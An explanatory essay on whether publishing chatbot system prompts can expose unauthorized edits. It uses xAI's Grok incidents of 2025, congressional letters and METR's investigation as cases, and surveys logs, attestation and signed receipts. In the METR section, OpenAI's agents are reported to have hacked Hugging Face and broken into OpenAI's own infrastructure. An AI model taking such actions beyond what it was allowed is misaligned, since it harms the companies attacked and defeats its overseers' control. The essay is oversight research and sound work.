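Almost any company would replace an embarrassing prompt, so the corrected text doesn't change the odds that a rogue employee was responsible. The company's own record is only slightly better evidence, because a company willing to disown a manager's decision might also delete the approval, though it couldn't delete it from a copy that an outsider holds. The 10% in the last row allows for a manager who approved the line in conversation, with no written record.

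The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who first thought a manager was four times as likely as a lone employee to be responsible would move to odds of 9 to 4 in favour of the lone employee, a probability of about 69%.

The wording of a bad line can help to identify a fault. A new sentence about a particular politician is hard to explain as an accident, but a sentence that the company used months earlier could have come back with an old file. A complete revision history would let outsiders check whether the sentence was old. Publication can therefore sometimes let outsiders tell a fault from a deliberate edit, but it can't show who approved the edit.

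### xAI's account of February 2025

Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump named both men, so it was almost certainly deliberate. Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee, a description specific enough that colleagues could probably have worked out whom he meant and known whether the story was true. A company covering for a manager might tell the same story, but it would risk exposure, which favours his account a little.

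Grok's later behaviour is some evidence against the rogue-employee account. Its answers about Musk and Trump stayed guarded after xAI removed the line, and The Decoder found it more cautious on subjects such as climate change too. If the company wanted softer answers, a manager is more likely to have wanted the line. But ordinary retraining can also make a chatbot more cautious, so this evidence is weak as well. xAI released neither the employee's name nor a review record, either of which could have been stronger evidence.

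### Doubts about the explanation of May 2025

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok while it was still bringing up "white genocide". According to Newsday, she posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots usually vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and by mistake made it appear too often.

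Her test is good evidence that someone wrote an instruction, but it doesn't show whether that person had permission. The mistake she describes is slightly more likely if nobody reviewed the edit, because a reviewer who tried a few ordinary questions would probably have noticed it. But the mistake would be just as likely if an executive had ordered staff to skip the review.

Other doubts concerned Musk. Gizmodo pointed out that Grok had contradicted a post he shared the day before the edit, which gave him a motive. It also cited a report that in 2023, after a Super Bowl post by President Biden drew more views than his own, Musk flew to San Francisco to demand changes to the platform's algorithm. That precedent is a reason to start with higher odds that the order came from the top, but it isn't evidence about what happened on 14 May.

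The edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. in California, which prompted jokes about Musk's sleeping habits. Gizmodo noted that he was travelling in the Middle East with President Trump, and that it was early afternoon in Qatar. Either Musk or an employee working late could have made an edit at that time. Gizmodo acknowledged that staff might have tried to tilt Grok in Musk's favour without being asked, in which case they would have had the same motive as him.

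Raw Story's *'Too tidy'* quotes Nitish Pahwa of Slate, who found xAI's explanation "a little too tidy" and doubted that one anonymous staffer could steer an $80 billion chatbot without anyone noticing. His objection is weaker than it seems, since a single edit reaches every user and xAI had admitted to a similar lapse in February. His question about the company's oversight is still fair, whoever made the change.

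Grok's scepticism on 15 May about the Holocaust death toll led to a separate dispute. In a Bloomberg column that TechCentral republished, Dave Lee reports that xAI blamed a "programming error", an explanation he found "hard to swallow". Lee thought the answer followed from Grok's approved instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. He could quote those instructions because xAI had just put them on GitHub.

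But Lee was too confident. The Decoder found that by 21 May Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources for questions about the Holocaust. If the sceptical line was still in the prompt then, it can't have caused the earlier answer by itself.

Outsiders had little else to go on. xAI named nobody and, Engadget reported, didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI said it had conducted "a thorough investigation" but didn't say how, who led it or which records it checked. Some of the public evidence also disappeared when someone deleted many of Grok's replies within hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

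CNN and Raw Story attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI, but the "unauthorized modification" in the company's statement could also have been an edit that Musk ordered outside the review process. News reports that an employee was responsible are not additional evidence for xAI's explanation if they only repeat it.

### The fault of July 2025 and the questions from Congress

In July xAI blamed a fault in the code that prepares Grok's input. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes its claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". News From The States quotes a post from that Saturday in which Musk said his team had spent hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have meant Grok's politics in general, but if he meant the Hitler posts, he contradicted his company's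 explanation.

Representatives Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer led a letter to Musk that month. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), from Gottheimer's office, quotes the letter's concern about "the internal actions that led to this dark turn". The signatories asked what xAI had recently changed in Grok, why, and what it had intended.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, replied in August. Jewish Insider, which obtained her letter, reports that she called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She repeated the explanation about old instructions and said xAI had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. She also listed remedies, including more testing before release. Suozzi said he was encouraged by the thorough response but warned AI companies to guard against bigoted outputs.

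Lim's reply is better evidence than an unsigned post on X because it puts a named officer on record with a specific explanation, and a false statement to members of Congress could have legal consequences. But the passages that Jewish Insider quotes don't identify who released the update, who had written the old instructions or who had retired them. An earlier dated copy of those instructions would have supported her account, but xAI's GitHub history didn't contain one, since at least one of the lines had never appeared there.

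xAI had also added a line welcoming "politically incorrect" claims only two days before the posts. Since the revived instructions had a similar spirit, a sceptic could suspect that someone restored them on purpose. The code change itself, with the reason its author gave for it at the time, would be the best evidence on that point.

A second letter, sent on 21 July by a bipartisan group of senators and House members, went into more detail about approvals (U.S. Senate, 2025). The lawmakers asked whether xAI had departed from its usual process for the 14 May update, which checks it had introduced since then, and whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any signs of antisemitism. They requested written answers by 11 August, but no public reply is known.

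A third group, made up of House Democrats, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth after the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. According to Jewish Insider, they asked whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the government's version of Grok, and what would prevent unauthorized changes. Jewish Insider reported no answer. If Musk could change Grok without leaving a record, the absence of an approval would not be much evidence of whether he had ordered a change.

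### When publication makes a false account riskier

The best argument for publication is that it limits what a company can plausibly claim later. Suppose Example Labs publishes every version of Fern's prompt, and the line praising one party has been public for two weeks when users start to complain. Managers can't deny that the line existed. If they say an employee added it without permission, they have to explain why nobody at the company noticed it in a text that anyone could read.

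xAI's "politically incorrect" line of July 2025 is a real example. The company removed it, but readers could see when it had appeared on GitHub and when it had gone. xAI never blamed an employee for that line. It might not have done so anyway, but the public record would have made the claim much harder to defend.

A record that starts before an incident also limits what a company can credibly claim about a line it never published. If the company says the edit happened at 3:15 a.m. on a Wednesday, a user who extracted the same line on Tuesday can contradict it. An honest company benefits too, because it can point to a long series of prompts without the bad line.

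If staff upload prompts by hand, as xAI's did, a line missing from the published prompt may have bypassed the official process, or a manager may have withheld it. Automatic uploads would show the line in either case, but readers would know whether anyone had approved it only if the entry also identified the reviewer.

The argument therefore holds if the company starts publishing before the incident, publishes all the instructions and keeps them up to date, and if outsiders keep copies or have a public log that the company can't quietly rewrite. xAI started publishing too late for the May edit, and its published instructions were incomplete in July. A line on GitHub also helps against a later denial only if the company can't dismiss the upload as a mistake, which it can do more easily when a person copies the files by hand.

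### Evidence that would settle the question

The records that could decide between the accounts are ordinary ones at a software company:

| Record | If an employee acted alone | If a manager approved | If a fault was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | An employee's account edits the prompt outside the usual process | An account edits it after a request, or the manager's own account does | No edit to the line; a software release at the time it appeared |
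| Review record | No approval, or a forged one | An approval, or an instruction to skip review | Approval of a different change |
| Staff messages | Surprise when colleagues find the line | Discussion of the line beforehand | Discussion of the release, but not of the line |
| Old versions | The line is new | The line is probably new | The line may be an old one |

No single row is conclusive. An access log identifies an account, but two people may share it or someone may have stolen the password. A manager can give an order by phone, without putting it in writing. An investigator would need to compare the records and interview the people involved, preferably without their superiors in the room.

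The investigator would then have to publish a finding under their own name, listing what they had examined and what the company had withheld. They would not need to name the employee, because there are good reasons to protect someone who made a foolish edit from harassment, and the public mainly needs to know whether a manager was involved. "A former OpenAI employee did it" is less informative than "we read the messages and interviewed both people, and found no sign of an order".

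### How METR investigated OpenAI

In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation of this general kind, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), though it examined the behaviour of AI agents. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. The investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

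OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. According to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, investigators could read the agents' logs only on the premises and could examine only the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the wider incident had lasted two months. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging the severity of the incident.

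The investigation also showed that a little more time can change a finding considerably. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. Cotra said the investigators learned only on their last day how the agents had organised themselves. An investigator who checked only one batch of approval records at xAI could have missed just as much.

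OpenAI removed some confidential information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and acknowledged weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. Even so, the report gave the investigators' names, a description of their access and 91 pages of findings, while xAI published none of these for its "thorough investigation" of May 2025.

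An inquiry into a rogue employee would be simpler in some respects. The METR team used AI to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and Wijk said the AI often accepted the agents' reasoning too readily. Someone investigating a prompt edit might have to examine only one file, a few people and the events of a single night.

The evidence would also be harder to obtain. The transcripts recorded the agents' reasoning, whereas an employee and a manager may have talked without leaving a record and can agree on a story afterwards. METR was explaining an attack that OpenAI had already admitted its agents carried out. In a prompt case, people dispute who was responsible, and the company that controls the records has a stake in the answer.

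METR has since called for independent investigations after incidents. Most of the questions The Decoder lists from METR's proposal are about models, such as whether the agents deceived people and whether a training run reinforced the behaviour. But the method also includes interviews with employees, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An investigator could use those interviews to ask who approved a prompt.

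### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In principle, such evaluators are well placed to investigate a claim about a rogue employee, because they could already be working there when the incident happens.

In October, Anthropic gave details of the access it grants METR, an outside evaluator. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may challenge these publicly without revealing the withheld information.

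Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information are off limits. The limit on privileged information could matter a great deal in a case about a rogue employee, because companies often have lawyers investigate staff misconduct, and the interview notes and conclusions may then be privileged. METR might be able to see who edited a prompt but not what the employee told Anthropic's lawyers. Reuters does not specify whether the team's access includes the approval records for prompts.

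Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, which is for narrow investigations, need the company's approval to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, also runs a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody with significant commercial ties to a lab should assess that lab.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, all for limited pilots. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, that OpenAI limits who they can talk to, and that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An unauthorized prompt edit would breach those practices.

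The terms for one assessor, Apollo Research, bar it from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that a manager had ordered a change to ChatGPT's prompt, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as the manager's message, before it could report the claim. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

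## What would prove that the published prompt is the one in use?

Chatbot users currently have no way to prove that the published prompt is the one in use. The closest thing to proof is attestation, in which a server's hardware signs a statement of what software it is running. Apple uses attestation to protect the privacy of AI requests, but no large chatbot provider appears to use it for a system prompt.

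| Measure | What it would prove | Whom a reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic publication | Very little, though staff could no longer forget to publish | The developer, and anyone who can change its release software |
| Transparency log | That nobody has altered or removed an entry | The developer, to enter every prompt it runs |
| Attestation | That a server runs a particular piece of software, including any prompt inside it | The chip maker, and whoever examined the software |
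| Signed receipts | That the developer gave a certain answer to a certain request | The developer, about how it produced the answer |
| Open-source tool on the user's computer | What the tool sends to the developer | The developer, about what its servers do next |

### Automatic publication

When a company releases a new system prompt, a program usually copies the file to its servers. Willison proposed that xAI's public repository update itself at each release, which would require the same program to copy the file to GitHub too. In a stricter version, the servers would load their prompt from the public repository, so an employee would have to change the public file to change Grok's prompt.

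The program could also post a dated "no change" entry every day. Readers could then tell a month without changes from an abandoned repository, which is hard to do with xAI's files after November 2025.

But the company controls the program that does the copying. An employee with enough access could edit the file directly on a server, or switch the copying off, and outsiders would see nothing unusual. xAI never said whether the May 2025 edit went through its normal release software, so it is unclear whether automatic publication would have exposed it. Automatic publication would probably have missed the line xAI blamed in July 2025, which came back through the code that prepares Grok's input.

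### Transparency logs

Even if publication is automatic, a company can rewrite the record later. A transparency log is a public list that makes such changes detectable. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints computed from a text. A common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Changing even one bit of the input produces a completely different fingerprint (*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, 2026). Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

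A company can also publish the hash of a text it wants to keep private. Anthropic could do this for Claude's tool instructions. In a later dispute, it could give the text to an investigator, who would compute the hash and confirm that the text hadn't changed. Someone might guess a very short text by hashing likely candidates until one matched, but adding random characters before hashing prevents this.

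To check one entry in a plain list of hashes, a reader would need the whole list. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the hashes in pairs. Suppose the log for Fern, the invented chatbot, has eight entries, each a version of the prompt. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes of entries 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and hashes each joined pair. It combines the resulting four hashes into two in the same way, and those two into one, called the root, which depends on every entry. Example Labs signs the root with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

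A reader who saved version 3 of the prompt can check that it is in the log with only three hashes from Example Labs:

| Step | The reader has | Example Labs supplies | The reader computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hash of entry 3 | The hash of entry 4 | The hash for entries 3–4 |
| 2 | The hash for entries 3–4 | The hash for entries 1–2 | The hash for entries 1–4 |
| 3 | The hash for entries 1–4 | The hash for entries 5–8 | The root |

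If the result equals the signed root, the log contains version 3 word for word. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so proving that an entry is among a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026), a paper on recording what AI agents do, cites a log design in which 80 million entries needed only about 3 kilobytes of proof.

A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A reader who keeps one signed root from each visit can detect any later change to an old entry without saving the entries. Anthropic's archive does not offer this check.

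A dishonest company might keep two logs and show a harmless one to journalists. Suppose a journalist and a regulator each hold a signed root for the first nine entries of Fern's log. If the roots differ, Example Labs has signed two versions of the same history, and anyone can verify this from the signatures. If the regulator's root covers twelve entries instead, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the company can't produce if the first nine entries differ. The method works only if people compare their roots, so outside organisations would have to collect and publish them.

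Web certificates are the main precedent. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the real website, but a careless or dishonest issuer could give one to an impostor. *VCT* (2026), a paper on verifiable chatbot transcripts, describes Certificate Transparency, a system that requires issuers to record certificates in public logs. Browsers and independent monitors can check that a certificate is in a log and that no entries have been changed or removed. According to *Right to History*, the system now protects billions of certificates.

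A public log would work less well for prompts than for website certificates. A website's owner knows which certificates they requested and can recognise a false one, but only the reviewers at Example Labs know what they approved for Fern's prompt. A log would help an honest company catch a rogue edit, but outsiders could only judge whether an entry looked suspicious. Browser makers can also refuse certificates that aren't in a log. A chatbot's app usually comes from the same company as its prompt, so no independent party would be in a position to refuse an unlogged one.

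Users may also receive different prompts for ordinary reasons, such as a staged release. *VCT* similarly notes that two versions of a conversation don't necessarily mean that someone has cheated, because a conversation branches when a user edits an earlier message. A prompt log would have to list every version in use, and a reader would treat only an unlisted one as suspicious.

A company could enter one prompt in a log and run another on its servers. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to link the log to what actually runs, for the tools that chatbots call. The software checks and signs each request to use a tool before the tool runs, and then logs it. In tests with up to 50,000 requests, it rejected more than 98.7% of the requests that were expired, malformed or against the rules.

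A server could treat prompts the same way and refuse to load one without a valid signature. But Jamshidi and colleagues exclude attacks by insiders and assume that an attacker can't get the signing key. A rogue employee might already be able to use the key.

### How attestation works

Attestation uses evidence from the server itself. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a study of services that pass requests on to AI models, explains the usual method. Software is loaded into an enclave, a protected region of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or change. The hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the exact software in the enclave and signs it with a key that can be traced to the chip maker.

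Fern could use attestation like this:

1. Example Labs puts the prompt template, the code that fills in its blanks and the software that runs the model into one package. It publishes the package and enters the measurement in a transparency log.
2. A server loads the package into an enclave, which creates an encryption key. The hardware signs the measurement together with the public half of the key.
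3. The Fern app checks the signature and looks up the measurement in the log. If both are in order, it encrypts the user's message with the public key.
4. Only the enclave can decrypt the message, because the private half of the key never leaves it.

Bednar writes in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that if the machine restarts, the enclave loses its key and has to create a new one.

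Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust, But Verify* that users can't know whether a server answers them with the model in its enclave, since many parts of the server lie outside it. (Some of them work for organisations that offer a rival method of checking.) The encryption answers this objection, because a model outside the enclave can't answer a question that only the enclave can read.

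Users still have to trust several parties. The chip maker could sign a false statement, and physical or other indirect attacks can leak an enclave's contents. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* also lists the program that checks the attestation as one of the parts that must be correct. In Fern's case, Example Labs wrote that program and could release a version of the app that skips the check. An app from an independent developer would give better evidence.

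Everything that writes to the model's input would also have to be inside the enclave. If xAI had put only the model's software in an enclave, the old instructions it blamed in July 2025 would have arrived as ordinary input, and the attestation would still have been valid.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced a system of this kind in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a software release in a public log. Apple built the system to assure users that its servers don't keep their data, but the same mechanism could tie a server to a particular prompt.

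Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders list releases, check the log's consistency, and download and run a release on a Mac. Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available. A prompt released on those terms could be in use for weeks before outsiders could read it, although the hash in the log would stop the company from changing the text in the meantime.

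Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested the system independently and found no sign that its answers depended on earlier requests. This fits Apple's claim that it doesn't keep requests. But Apple publishes only part of the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the finished programs from it to confirm that the two match.

The servers also behaved differently from the published code in one respect. The code includes a check of the signature on a token that proves a device may use the service, but the servers accepted a token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros, apparently because Apple had not activated the check. Tokens that Apple describes as single-use worked between two and five times. Attackers couldn't get past the whole login process this way, but the tests show how hard it is to work out a server's behaviour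 from part of its code. Outsiders could likewise overlook a setting that switched a line of Fern's prompt on or off.

Apple's system also lets the company change some settings while a server is running and send it additional files, according to the contents list of Apple's security guide, as copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents. A developer who delivered a system prompt as one of those files would need to make sure that the attestation covered that file. Otherwise, an employee could change the prompt without changing the measurement.

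Until June 2026, Apple ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips, which other AI companies can't buy for their data centres. It then extended the service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel hardware, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. This suggests that other AI companies could attest large models on hardware they already use, though Apple said it would introduce the full protections gradually over the summer.

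The extension also reduces the need to trust a single chip maker. For components that could leak users' data, two independent vendors must vouch for the software. Apple keeps an append-only list of the Google hardware involved and still decides which software the servers may run.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined Apple's claims about its controls over the system that sets up these servers. Its report, in Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), covers May 2025 to April 2026. An audit can cover procedures that no chip measures, but it also requires trusting the auditor.

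### Does any chatbot provider attest its prompt?

None of the large providers appears to offer such proof. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues write in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that users of closed models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 can rely only on black-box checks, like testing the model's answers.

Researchers and smaller projects have built some of the parts. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside an enclave, then attesting to users that they are talking to the model that passed the tests. Private Verifiable Compute, an open-source project released in December 2025, gives a private AI chatbot as an example of what developers could build with it, according to slides published by USENIX (2026), a computing association.

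A prototype in SaharaLabsAI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* comes closest to an attested prompt. Its software adds a safety instruction to an AI agent's system prompt to refer people who want financial advice to a licensed adviser. Users can verify that the software containing this instruction ran. But the developer's own prompt stays private, and SaharaLabsAI warns that a malicious developer could write one that defeats the instruction while the attestation remains valid. If other lines can contradict the approved one, attesting it gives users little assurance about the agent's answers.

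In principle, a company could prove which prompt it used without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing all the inputs. Example Labs could publish a hash of Fern's prompt and prove that an answer came from its model and that prompt, without sharing the model's weights.

Cryptographic proofs have been too slow to be practical. Yuan and colleagues cite 2024 research in which a proof for one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters took 13 minutes, about 100 times as long as generating the answer. Newer methods may be faster, but a popular chatbot would need a proof for every reply. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares cryptographic proofs, enclaves and having several computers repeat the calculation, and concludes that none is sufficient for today's AI agents, which call models through APIs.

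### Signed receipts

A company could sign its answers without moving its models into enclaves. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a format for doing this with existing APIs. A customer's software adds a short field to its request, and the answer comes back with a signed receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer. The customer recomputes both hashes, and they won't match if a reseller altered the request or the answer on the way.

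According to Guan, a valid receipt doesn't prove that there is no hidden prompt, that a particular set of weights produced the answer, or that the provider was honest about anything it didn't sign. If the provider is dishonest, the receipt proves only that the provider signed it. AEX is also only a prototype, which Guan tested on simulated services.

A provider that changes a request before running it can optionally sign a hash of the changed version as well as the original, which could reveal that a hidden prompt exists. If OpenAI did this, a developer whose request to GPT-5 had gained a date and other instructions would see two different hashes. The developer would know that OpenAI had changed something but couldn't read the added text. A provider that wanted to hide the addition could leave out the second hash.

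Receipts could still help after an incident. In May 2025 many of Grok's replies about South Africa disappeared from X within hours. With a signed receipt, a user could prove that Grok had given a particular answer, even after someone deleted the post.

*AIR v1* (2026) combines receipts with attestation. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. Software inside an enclave would sign a receipt containing the model's identity and hashes of the input and output. In Apple's method, a user's device refuses to send a private message to an unverified server. Receipts would suit a bot like Grok on X better, because the posts it answers are already public and X could attach a receipt to each reply.

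If the hashed input included the system prompt, a reader could try to rebuild that input from the published template, hash it and compare the results. But the hashes would match only if the reader reproduced the input exactly, down to the spaces, including everything the software had filled in, such as the time and any search results.

Another draft, *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), specifies a smaller receipt for decisions made by AI systems. This receipt doesn't depend on an enclave, so it shows only what the holder of the signing key chose to attest.

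### Tools that run on the user's computer

Users can check much more when the software that assembles the prompt runs on their own machine. With OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for example, a programmer can compile the program from its public source code and record what it sends to OpenAI. Zingg and colleagues also mention reproducible builds, which let anyone confirm that a finished program came from the published source code. A programmer who takes these steps doesn't have to trust OpenAI about the text that leaves their computer.

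They do have to trust OpenAI about what happens to the text after that. Its servers can add instructions, as they do when they give GPT-5 the date, and can send the request to a different model. Publishing the tool's code doesn't reveal any of this.

xAI's coding tool Grok Build shows how much can depend on the server. In July 2026 users discovered that the tool was uploading whole directories of files to xAI's cloud storage. One user reported that it had taken password databases and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. According to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*, xAI disabled the uploads and published the tool's source code, about 844,530 lines, to rebuild trust. The upload code was still there, though inactive.

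A few hours later, the security researcher who had reported the uploads repeated the tests with the same version of the tool on the same computer. The uploads had stopped because the tool was now receiving settings from xAI's servers that turned uploading off.

The source code shows which settings the tool accepts, but not which ones the server will send later. A coding tool could fetch part of its system prompt in the same way, and its published code would then show the request for extra instructions but not the instructions themselves. Recording the tool's network traffic would reveal them. The researcher found the uploads this way while the source code was still private. But this method covers only the recorded sessions, so an instruction that xAI sent to a few other users for an hour could go unnoticed.

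People who use a chatbot on a website can't do this, because the company's servers usually assemble the prompt. Users' computers send only the message and perhaps some settings.

### Who approved the text?

Suppose an Example Labs employee bypasses the reviewers and adds a line to Fern's prompt. If the release software accepts the file, it will publish the line, enter it in the log and load it into an enclave. Users' apps will accept the attestation, and every other check will succeed, because the published prompt matches the running one. Outsiders will know what the line said and when it appeared, but not whether anyone approved it.

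A signature has the same limit. Apple says its devices trust only software it has "cryptographically approved". This approval shows that someone used Apple's signing key, which is strong evidence that no outsider changed the software but weak evidence that no employee allowed to use the key did.

A company could require two or more people to approve a prompt by signing it before a server would load it. A lone employee could then release an edit only by deceiving a colleague or using that colleague's key. Jamshidi and colleagues mention threshold signing, in which several key holders have to act together, as one way to deal with the insider attacks they left out.

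If the log included the signatures, readers would know that two keys were used to approve the line, but not whether the second person had read it or whether an executive had told both people to sign. An investigator would still need to read the staff's messages and interview them to find that out.

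## What does publication cost, and does any rule require it?

Publishing a system prompt can help users get around a chatbot's safeguards and help rivals copy its design. But many prompts leak anyway, so publishing often adds little to these risks. The American and European rules that mention system prompts don't require developers to publish them.

### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Neumann, Pi and Singh list the usual reasons for keeping prompts confidential. Secrecy can help prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads. It can also stop users from finding weak points in the safety rules, and it protects methods that a company considers its own.

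Publishing a prompt carries some security risk, because a user who knows the exact wording of a rule can look for a request it doesn't cover. The prompt may also describe how the product is set up, which would help an attacker. A company can remove such details from the published text or keep them out of the prompt.

The rest is hard to keep secret. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed research on prompts and found reports of high success in extracting them with many methods and from many models, although some papers claim that defensive instructions work well. In July 2025, Neumann, Pi and Singh collected 170 prompts for general-purpose products from public collections, some of them from open-source products. They got only 32 from official sources, and more than half of those were Microsoft templates. About 65,900 GitHub users had starred (liked or bookmarked) the most popular collection.

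Leaked prompts help attackers more than they help people checking for tampering, so a company that keeps its prompt secret hinders the checkers more. An attacker can work from a roughly correct copy, because they can try a request and see whether it succeeds. Someone looking for an unauthorized sentence needs the exact text and the time it was in use.

Anthropic publishes most of the safety rules, which also weakens the security argument. The company probably would not do this if reading them made Claude much easier to misuse.

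Copying is less of a worry for large developers. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh found that a prompt's effects can vary with the model, the subject and small changes in phrasing, so a rival that copied Claude's prompt might get little from it. xAI released Grok's prompts under a licence that lets others reuse them. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model has more to lose, since the prompt may be a large part of that product.

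Developers also want to change prompts quickly, as OpenAI did late on a Sunday night to make ChatGPT flatter users less. Publication needn't slow them down, because a company can fix the problem and post the new text an hour later.

The drawback comes after publication, when people argue about the new text. Critics can quote a line out of context or blame it for an answer it didn't cause, as Dave Lee may have done with Grok's instruction to be "extremely skeptical". To avoid such arguments, a company might drop a useful but awkward rule or move it into text it doesn't publish. This objection is harder to answer than the others because publishing the prompt could then make it less complete.

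Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, propose a compromise in which developers would submit prompts to independent auditors before release and the public would see only whether a prompt had passed. This would keep the text private, but unauthorized edits usually come after release. The auditors would catch them only if they also received every later version, including any that an employee had tried to hide.

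### Does publication deter insiders?

An employee who expects the public to see an edit has a reason not to make it. But if staff upload prompts by hand, the employee can edit the chatbot's prompt without updating the public file, which might then make people less suspicious.

The deterrent would be stronger if the servers loaded their prompt from the public file. Even then, it would matter most for subtle edits. Users noticed the February and May 2025 edits within days from Grok's answers, before xAI had published any prompts. Without a public record, a line that shifted answers on one subject by a few percentage points could go unnoticed for months.

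Publication may have more influence on managers, who know that a line they approve will appear under the company's name. xAI's record suggests this influence has limits. In July 2025 the company published a line allowing "politically incorrect" claims and removed it only after Grok's posts caused an outcry.

The threat of punishment might deter insiders more than publication would. Lin and colleagues cite a Shanghai court that sent two developers to prison for writing and modifying system prompts so that their AI companion app would produce prohibited content. They did it for profit and on their own product, so the case differs from a rogue edit at a large company. And a court could punish a rogue employee only if the company's records identified them.

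Nobody seems to have measured whether publication deters employees.

### What users want to know

Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 people. They showed them real system prompts from Anthropic and xAI, then asked about benefits, risks and how much users should be able to see. Many participants knew the technology well. About 44% used AI at least once a day, and only 12% had neither known nor suspected that system prompts existed.

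About 68% definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when a chatbot gives legal, medical or financial advice. The other 11% didn't want any. These percentages are not reliable estimates for all chatbot users because the sample wasn't random. Even with a random sample of the same size, the combined figure of 89% would have a margin of error of about six points.

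Participants could choose from ten reasons for transparency and ten against it. On average they chose about five for and fewer than two against. They chose trust most often, followed by learning the AI's abilities and limits. But the survey described the trust option as wanting "to feel confident the system is being transparent about how it works". That is close to wanting transparency for its own sake, so its popularity is weak evidence of what people would do with a prompt.

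Many participants also saw valid arguments against publication. About 73% accepted security risks as one, 57% accepted the risk of misuse, and 40% accepted that people might use prompts as political weapons. The survey did not measure how much extra risk they would accept in return for seeing the prompts, so it can't settle how to balance the two.

Their preferences about format matter more for detecting tampering. Only 27% wanted to see the full prompt, while 23% preferred a summary, which might leave out a sentence that an employee had added. More of them, 55%, wanted information when the system was updated, and a notice inside the app would reach far more people than an archive on a documentation site. But the company could send one only for edits it knew about, and a manager who wanted to hide a change wouldn't send one.

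### Does anyone read published prompts closely?

A few people monitor published prompts. Simon Willison tracks Anthropic's daily, and in July 2025 Lucas Hansen linked Grok's political shift to new lines in its prompt on GitHub within a day or two. Publication can work as a check even with few readers, because software can pick out the changed lines and one person who understands them can alert everyone else. But the check is fragile because so few people do this work, and most of them have no obligation to continue.

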